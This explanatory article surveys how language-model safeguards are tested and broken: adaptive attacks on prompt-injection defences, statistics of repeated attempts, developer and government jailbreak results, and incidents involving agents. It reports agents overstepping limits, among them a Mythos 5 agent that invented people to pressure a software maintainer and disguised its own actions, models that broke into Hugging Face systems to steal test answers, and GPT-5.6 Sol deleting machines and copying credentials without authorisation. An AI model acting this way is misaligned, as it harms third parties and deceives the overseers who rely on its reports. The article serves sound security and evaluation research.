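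For images, a short program that follows the gradient can be far better than a person at finding inputs that defeat a defence. Text is harder to search because a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. One well-known gradient attack takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise just 20 tokens. Without a fast and reliable attack, many researchers tested language-model defences on lists of old prompts or with generic attack programs given little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

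"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences. For each one, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient methods, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an evolutionary search, and an online competition with over 500 people. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests had reported success rates near zero for most of the 12.

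| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
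| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 95% |

Against static attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had failed as little as 1 percent of the time, and MetaSecAlign had failed 2 percent of the time. A developer who saw only those figures would have had no reason to doubt them.

The result for MELON gives a rough measure of how much it helps to keep a defence secret. When Nasr and colleagues attacked it, their search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95 percent of the time with full details. Secrecy therefore stopped roughly one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is helpful but not much to rely on.

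The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so the results aren't due to lenient grading. But their attackers had advantages that real ones may lack. Against the detectors, for instance, the search program had access to the detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues also assumed plentiful computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their figures therefore don't show whether a defence is worth having. They acknowledge that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

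People were the strongest attackers overall. On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants succeeded in all of them and the automated search in 69 percent. A test with only automated attacks can therefore miss failures. Expert government testers have likewise found universal jailbreaks in systems that had passed their developers' tests. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the automated search.

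### What happens after the first attempt

If each attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures that can test this formula. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7 percent of the time against Opus 4.5. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100.

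| Attempts | Independence formula | Two groups of scenarios | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 61% | 63% |

The formula is fairly close at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100. It assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable, but some are much easier to attack than others. The middle column of the table comes from a model in which each attempt has a 7.7 percent chance of success in 61 percent of scenarios and no chance in the other 39 percent. Those two numbers come from the measured rates at one and ten attempts, so the model's 61 percent at 100 attempts is a prediction, and it is two points below the measured rate.

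Real scenarios surely don't fall into two such neat groups, and other mixtures would fit about as well. But any mixture bends the curve in the same direction. If scenario i has success probability p<sub>i</sub>, and there are n scenarios, the average success rate after k independent attempts is

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

where p̄ is the average of the p<sub>i</sub>. The two sides are equal for k greater than 1 only if all scenarios have the same probability. Easy scenarios fall early, and further attempts at them add nothing, while the hard ones hold out.

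A more extreme example comes from Anthropic's test of Opus 5 controlling a computer through its screen. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54 percent of all attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All of the successes were in one scenario, where about 7.5 percent of attempts succeeded. The independence formula would have predicted at least one success in about nine scenarios. This concentration narrows down where a developer needs to look for the cause.

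A curve can also flatten because the attempts are too similar. If an attacker sends an identical prompt to a model that always gives the same answer, 100 attempts reveal no more than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every attempt produced a new response.

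A tester doesn't need to repeat the experiment for every budget. If M recorded attempts at one scenario include c successes, the chance that a random selection of N of them contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{M-c}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}$$

If 10 of 200 attempts succeed, an attacker limited to 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 55 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the order of the attempts does not matter. An attacker who learns does better on later attempts, so the calculation gives the wrong success rate for a given number of attempts. Such an attacker can also succeed more often than the first attempt's success rate would predict if attempts were independent.

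### Extending the curve

Testing with thousands of attempts is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that submits many random variations of a request and stops at the first success. They found that the success rate after N attempts, ASR(N), approximately followed a power law across many models and types of input:

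$$-\ln \mathrm{ASR}(N)=a\,N^{-b}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 10 percent of the time with 10 attempts and 32 percent with 100. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate then falls by half, from 2.30 to 1.15. If it follows a power law, it halves again each time the number of attempts grows tenfold, which gives a forecast of 56 percent at 1,000 attempts and 75 percent at 10,000. Hughes and colleagues used this pattern to forecast success rates with a tenth of the samples.

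A power law can arise simply from averaging over unequal requests. The share of requests that still resist after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. For large N, this average depends almost entirely on requests with very small p. If their density near zero is proportional to p<sup>b−1</sup>, then

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(N)\approx C\int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp=\frac{C\,\Gamma(b)}{N^{b}}$$

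where C is a constant and Γ is the gamma function. Each request becomes exponentially less likely to hold out, but the average falls only as a power of N, because there are always some harder requests left. When ASR(N) is close to 1, −ln ASR(N) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR(N), so this matches the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. Another group had reported that success starts to grow exponentially at large N, but according to *Escaping Alignment*, this could be a side effect of small datasets. A finite test set has a hardest request, and once it is the only one left, the curve follows that request's own exponential, even though the attack hasn't changed. A developer who extrapolates to a million attempts is therefore relying on the few hardest requests in the test set.

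### Prompt-injection results from the developers

In early 2026 Anthropic published unusually detailed prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that attack success rates ranged from 0 percent for coding to 78.6 percent for control of a computer screen, and that they also depended on whether the attacker had one attempt or as many as 200. An average over the two settings would have misled anyone who used the model for only one of these tasks. At that time, OpenAI had published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google had reported only relative improvements for Gemini 3, which don't show how often attacks succeed.

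Anthropic's later coding test, which used Opus 4.8 and an automated attacker from Gray Swan called Shade, did not repeat the earlier result of zero. Shade succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios when the model answered without extended thinking. Both the model and the attacker had changed, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure a decline in robustness.

Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better than Opus 4.8 in all three of Anthropic's adaptive tests. In the table, the first figure is the share of attempts that succeeded and the second is the number of scenarios with at least one success. Both models used extended thinking.

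| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Screen control | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Anthropic describes the threat model as deliberately permissive. The attacker could practise on the test scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with every attempt. But in the coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models and wasn't retrained for Opus 5. An attacker trained against Opus 5 might find more attacks that work.

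*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article in The Decoder, takes its headline from the browser result but explains that the zero depends on the added safeguards. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent of scenarios, even if the 129 are typical of real use. A larger or more expensive model isn't necessarily safer here. Without the safeguards, attacks in the browser succeeded 0.93 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7 percent against Claude Mythos 5, yet Mythos 5 did nearly as well as Sonnet 5 in coding.

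To compare different companies' models, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a public Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. If attempts against Sol were independent, its 15-attempt figure would be 38 percent, so its weaknesses are also concentrated in certain scenarios.

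This benchmark allows retries but not adaptation, since all the attacks come from a fixed collection. The choice of attacks can also favour some models over others. For example, participants in the competition had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's results aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an attack success rate after 15 attempts of 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is not directly comparable with the 2.0 percent for Opus 5, because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, on which Sol's rate was 27.0 percent instead of 20.0. The difference between Sol and Astra within OpenAI's own test is better evidence of progress.

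OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI attacker that it trains for the purpose. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the share of GPT-Red's indirect injections that succeeded against each version of GPT-5.6. These can be compared with the rates after 15 attempts in Anthropic's test:

| Model | GPT-Red, per attempt | Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts |
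|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The order of the three is exactly reversed between the two attackers. Luna was the most robust against one and the least robust against the other, so a ranking based on one source of attacks may not hold for another.

How much Astra improves on Sol also depends on the attacker. GPT-Red's success rate fell from 3.77 percent against Sol to 0.21 percent against Astra, a factor of 18. On the Gray Swan attacks, the success rate after 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three. The two measures differ, but a plausible reason for the gap is that OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra. The smaller improvement is probably a better guide to how Astra will do against unfamiliar attackers.

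### OpenAI's worst-case defender score

For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports a worst-case defender success rate. With a budget of n attempts, the model gets credit for a scenario only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. If a<sub>ij</sub> is 1 when attempt j succeeds in scenario i and 0 otherwise, the score over m scenarios is

$$D(n)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-a_{ij})$$

This is simply 1 minus the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once.

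Each attempt is a conversation in which the attacker can ask a harmless question first, read the answer and change strategy over several turns. A single-turn test, in which the attacker sends one message and the tester scores the reply, can't detect a failure that develops gradually. It also matters whether the attacker's budget is counted in conversations or messages, since 15 conversations of 20 messages each give an attacker 300 chances to learn something about the model.

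The grader's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, as the model's do. If a model never gives unsafe help but the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of its conversations, the model would score about 37 percent after 100 attempts. OpenAI warned in July that scores at high budgets would vary more because the grader also has to be right every time, and it called the results directional rather than definitive.

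Astra scored higher than earlier OpenAI models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. The test covered only the model itself, without the classifiers that screen for dangerous content in the released product. OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance in Astra's successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

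Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives a different kind of result. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring this is depends on how hard people had looked, so a defender score with a stated budget is easier to interpret.

### Signs of a weak test

**Saturated attacks.** If every recent model gets a nearly perfect score, the attacks are probably too old or too easy. On OpenAI's test of known attacks against connectors (links to services such as email), the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same model failed in 20 percent of cases when an attacker had 15 tries at the Gray Swan scenarios. OpenAI has since dropped the connector test because it was saturated, and Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 system card, published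 in April, contained only one prompt injection result, a score on known connector attacks.

A one-attempt success rate is appropriate when an attacker has only one chance, which is rare. Even someone who plants a single web page and never changes it gets a new attempt with each agent that reads it. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, a page that 1,000 agents read would divert two of them on average.

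Many tests use an AI model to decide whether an answer was harmful. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these graders like other models, and that an automated search may find attacks that the grader counts as successful but that cause no real failure. A grader can also miss harmful answers, which makes the defence look better than it is. For agents, a program can often check the outcome directly, for example whether an email left the account. Anthropic's browser test uses this kind of check. For dangerous advice there is usually no such program, so people need to read at least a sample of the answers.

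A developer who trains on a benchmark's attacks, or keeps adjusting a filter until it blocks them, can get a very low failure rate on that benchmark without blocking many other attacks. In the 2025 experiments, defences that trained on known attacks did no better against new attacks than defences that only changed the prompt. To reduce this problem, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data. But both that attacker and the one behind the other half had developed their prompts against earlier GPT models. Those models are therefore almost certain to score badly on the tests, so comparing them with Astra exaggerates the improvement. A fairer comparison would give a new attacker the same budget against each model.

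## Rare failures in released systems

Developers test their models before release, but outsiders then attack the models, and users put them into situations that nobody tested. The public record from 2025 and 2026 includes jailbreaks that experts found within hours and AI agents that broke into real websites even though no attacker had misled them. Average-case training helps explain some of these failures. Others have simpler causes, such as a tester who left an internet connection open by mistake.

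### 1.8 million attacks on 22 models

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a month-long public competition to attack AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, sponsored it together with several developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models, a few of them not yet released, in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to get it to reveal another patient's data. The competition awarded $171,800 in prizes for the number and speed of successful attacks.

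The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. The competition mainly measured the share of sessions that ended in a violation. That share was higher, at 12.7 percent, because an attacker could try several times in one session.

Participants got every model to break its rules in every scenario. This doesn't help much in comparing the models, because the 968 combinations of model and scenario received about 1,860 attempts each on average. Even a model that failed on only one attempt in 400 would have had a 99 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,860 independent attempts. The share of sessions in which participants succeeded is more informative, and Anthropic's Claude models did best on that measure.

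Attacks planted in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 percent. One plausible reason is that developers had trained these models on many hostile user messages but few hostile documents, though the competition didn't test this.

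An attack on one model often worked on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks which broke the more robust models tended to break the weaker ones too, and that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. One attack could be reused by changing only the request inside it, and it worked for 58 percent of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 percent on Llama 3.3 70B. If weaknesses came only from random choices during training, as in the simplified networks that D'Amour and colleagues analysed, they would differ from model to model. The overlap suggests common causes, such as similar training data and methods. It also lets an attacker practise on one model and then attack another.

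Gray Swan selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. With one attack per behaviour, the models failed on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all of them. More capable models were not consistently harder to break. These results come from some of the best attacks out of 1.8 million, so they don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

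The agents' tools were simulated, so nobody lost data or money. Models released since then resist single prompt injections much better. Gray Swan has kept testing them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, lists six further rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, all on prompt injections meant to cause irreversible harm.

### What government experts found in hours

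AISI also attacks companies' safeguards itself, often before a model is released. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that every leading model was still vulnerable, but that the effort required varied widely. For some models, it rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. This 42-fold increase is consistent with the 40-fold difference in expert effort that AISI gives for two models released six months apart. Effort also varied by topic, with getting help with biological misuse taking about five hours and getting other harmful content taking ten minutes.

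According to Davies, a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. If resistance were a by-product of better training overall, the link should be much stronger. Models seem to become hard to jailbreak mainly on the topics where their developers have worked on jailbreak resistance.

Ordinary tests and expert attacks can give very different results, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. Before releasing the model, OpenAI tested whether it followed the company's cybersecurity policy on difficult requests it hadn't been trained on. The model followed the policy in 92.8 percent of cases based on real use and 97.5 percent of synthetic ones. With six hours of expert work, AISI then developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts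 as an agent.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, OpenAI raised those scores to 98.1 and 99.8 percent and added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, apparently with no loss of skill.

This is consistent with the high scores, which are averages over fixed requests, because AISI's experts could adapt their attacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave AISI the exact wording of its policy, the written reasoning of the model that checks conversations, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Ordinary attackers get none of this and would probably need longer, but they can spend months, while AISI had to finish before a release date.

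It is hard to say how much safer the released versions were. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but AISI could not check the final set-up because the version OpenAI sent back had a configuration error. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block each one before launch. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, much as new attackers kept finding variants of the ring attack on KataGo.

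OpenAI ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using over 700,000 GPU-hours. With the best jailbreak it found, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, while its safeguards were running. After further changes, it solved none with that jailbreak. AISI's experts still found jailbreaks that the search had missed, so a large computing budget is not enough to show that a search was thorough.

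### Five tests of the same safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally skilled at hacking and which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. Fable 5's classifiers block cybersecurity requests or pass them to a weaker model. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports how the classifiers performed when testers did not try to evade them. Anthropic reports the other test results.

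| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offensive tasks, no attempt at evasion | All blocked |
| Automated attacker with up to 400 turns, which could undo blocked steps | 5% of tasks completed |
| Public bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| AISI, first few hours | Answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws |
| AISI, about two more days | Some attacks with several steps, but no reliable way to complete long ones |

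The automated attacker had completed 57 percent of the tasks against Claude Opus 4.8 and 73 percent against Opus 4.7, so the new safeguards were a large improvement. Anthropic also points out that some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

The bounty participants spent roughly 1,000 hours, far more than AISI, and found less, but they couldn't automate their attacks through direct access to the model or go back a step after the classifiers blocked them. They were also attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. The number of attempts can therefore be misleading if most come from people with limited tools.

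Anthropic set an unusually concrete requirement that the classifiers withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect. Whether they met it depends on what counts as a failure. AISI got a forbidden answer past them within hours, but not a complete cyberattack in the two to three days it had spent on them by the release. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

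### Why FAR.AI found nothing

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and published a ranking, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) summarises. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks designed with expert guidance. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

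| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Random combinations of published attack techniques had a success rate of 6 percent on Grok 4.5 and 2 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With expert guidance on how to combine the same techniques, the rates rose to 77 and 46 percent. A tester who had tried only random combinations would have badly underestimated what a knowledgeable attacker could do.

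The two zeros are consistent with AISI's success against GPT-5.6 Sol because FAR.AI and AISI ran different searches. FAR.AI used published techniques that other developers already defend against, and the first version of its minimal standard deliberately leaves out complex attacks that adapt to the model's responses. AISI's experts developed new attacks and had inside information about Sol's safeguards. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 1,500 attacks would be compatible with a success rate of up to 0.2 percent, and that bound covers only attacks of the kind FAR.AI tried.

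The $14,200 minimum cost mentioned earlier likewise applies only to FAR.AI's search method. If an expert charged $300 an hour and needed eight hours to find a universal jailbreak for Sol, it would cost $2,400, about a sixth as much. That estimate leaves out the years it takes to become such an expert and the value of AISI's special access.

The leaderboard is still good evidence that existing methods can prevent failures of this kind. Average-case training is standard for all leading models, yet two of the four were vulnerable to hundreds of known attacks and the other two to none. FAR.AI attributes the difference to several independent layers of protection. But an attacker who only wants an answer can use whichever model is weakest, so one company's strong safeguards don't protect the public from another's weak ones.

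### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Within days of Fable 5's launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. As Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

A second report, from researchers at Amazon, described a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the report and on 12 June placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, effective immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

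The government treated the bypass as serious by acting so quickly, and there is a reasonable argument for that view. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's abilities, and only the safeguards keep the public from using them. SC Media quotes Etay Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, who called such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades". On this view, the code that Amazon obtained mattered less than that someone had got past the safeguards within three days.

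Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Fable 5 normally blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic judged that Amazon's technique unblocked only requests of this kind, for routine defensive work.

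The comparison is strong evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, an attacker gains nothing by getting it from Fable 5, and the bypass would rate very low in severity on the draft scales described earlier. The comparison is weaker evidence about what someone might have produced by developing the technique further. AISI had needed about two more days to get from single answers to multi-step tasks. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the outcome, although it reports that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

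The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days without it. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. By September, Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, according to Anthropic.

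The case provides little evidence about average-case training. Someone searching for errors found that a classifier had misjudged a borderline request, and most of the harm came from the response to that discovery. A shared severity scale might have led to a milder response, which is one reason Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Agents that attacked real systems unprompted

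Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no jailbreak or prompt injection. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems while it was testing AI agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents began to act against real people and organisations.

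In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

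AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The published totals allow a rough comparison of the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its only run with unsanctioned actions, reused an access token that another company's agent had left behind. A single early incident could therefore have led to several later ones.

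The test was part of the cause. AISI had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules, but other agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions. Every model had the same open internet connection, so the difference between them is probably due at least partly to the models themselves, unless the faulty instructions happened to affect mainly Mythos 5.

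Average-case training may have contributed to these failures. Training rewards an agent for completing tasks under typical conditions, and an almost impossible task with a live internet connection is far from typical. Mythos 5 failed often in this exercise, but such situations are rare, so a good average over ordinary tasks provides little evidence about how an agent will behave in them. This explanation is plausible but unproven. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that its actions were real, and an agent that believes it is in a simulation may be making a different kind of mistake.

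Tests before release had given some warning. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of overstepping. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. The incident seven weeks later doesn't refute that rating, since AISI had removed safeguards and nobody came to harm. But AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. AISI announced plans for an independent review of the incident with the evaluation group METR.

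### Misconfiguration and cheating

A case from the testing company Irregular has a much simpler explanation. Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access and asked them to attack a fictional target. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the target's name matched a real domain. According to OpenAI, one model apparently took the real website for part of the exercise, exploited a basic flaw in it, and then found and used login details for it. The model did roughly what its instructions asked, but it had been given false information. Better training might have made it more suspicious, but the main remedy is to disconnect the test environment from the internet.

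A separate incident at OpenAI is harder to blame on the set-up, because in this case nobody had left a connection open for the models. The company was testing its models' hacking skills without the usual classifiers, in an environment where they could only install software packages through an internal service. OpenAI reports that the models chained together vulnerabilities in its own research systems and in those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to take the answers to the test from Hugging Face's systems.

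The models had been instructed to pursue advanced attacks in the test, so it was not surprising in itself that they broke into computers, but they chose the wrong target. If a test scores only the final answer, a model gets the same score for stealing the answer as for working it out, and a model trained with similar scores may learn that both are acceptable. The fault lies in what the score rewards, so it would remain even if the training data covered every possible situation. It also seems to be common. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of cybersecurity skills.

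### Overstepping in ordinary work

These incidents all happened in hacking tests, where safeguards were off and the task was to attack something. OpenAI's records of programming work by its own staff are closer to normal use. OpenAI reports that in one case, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines, and when it couldn't find them where it looked, it deleted work on three others without asking. In another case, it copied login credentials between machines without its user's authorisation to restart a failed job.

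OpenAI grades such actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, and OpenAI has not seen any from GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare the models before release, OpenAI used the replay method described earlier to have GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same past conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size, though the absolute rate remained low.

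Of these cases, this one is the clearest evidence that the models themselves can cause such failures. Both models started from the same conversations, so a badly configured test can't explain the difference. OpenAI suspects that part of the reason is GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence, which also helps it finish long tasks. Training for success on typical tasks could favour such persistence, because it usually helps and only occasionally leads the model to delete the wrong machine.

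Newer models have not clearly improved in this respect. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without authorization in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Yet in OpenAI's tests, Astra had resisted jailbreaks and prompt injections better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can become harder for outsiders to misuse while becoming more likely to take unauthorized actions on its own, so developers have to test for the two separately.

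## Training and certifying a model against its worst inputs

When testers find inputs that make a model fail, developers can add them to the training data. This usually corrects the model's behavior on those inputs, but the objective is still an average over the training data, and an attacker can look for other inputs that cause failures. Some training methods therefore give the worst cases more weight in the objective. Certification goes further by proving that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the model's output, though so far it works mainly for classifiers and small changes.

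### Searching for the worst version of each input

Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which the model fails and training it on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single min-max objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

S is the set of changes the attacker may make to an input. For images, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most a fixed amount ε. The loss for each training image is then the highest loss that any permitted change can produce. The objective still averages these losses over the training images, so it gives no direct protection for types of image missing from the data.

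The inner search looks for the worst δ. It starts from a random permitted change, calculates for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss, and moves every pixel a small step α in that direction. If a step leaves the permitted set, the projection Π brings it back:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

After several search steps, the outer update adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. Mądry and colleagues used seven search steps for colour photos, so each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

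On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, a network with ordinary training classified 95.2 percent of unaltered test photos correctly. Adversarial training lowered that accuracy to 87.3 percent, but the same kind of network then classified 45.8 percent of photos correctly under the strongest attack, with ε set to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Adversarial training worked much better on handwritten digits. A single-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 percent, while the adversarially trained network classified 98.8 percent of digits correctly without an attack and 89.3 percent under the strongest one.

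Mądry and colleagues describe a low value of the objective as a guarantee against every attack in S. This holds if the inner search finds the true maximum loss, but the highest loss a search finds is only a lower bound on that maximum. To check how much the search might miss, they restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. For each image, the final losses were similar, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient methods won't find much higher losses on these networks, though they acknowledge that isolated worse points could exist.

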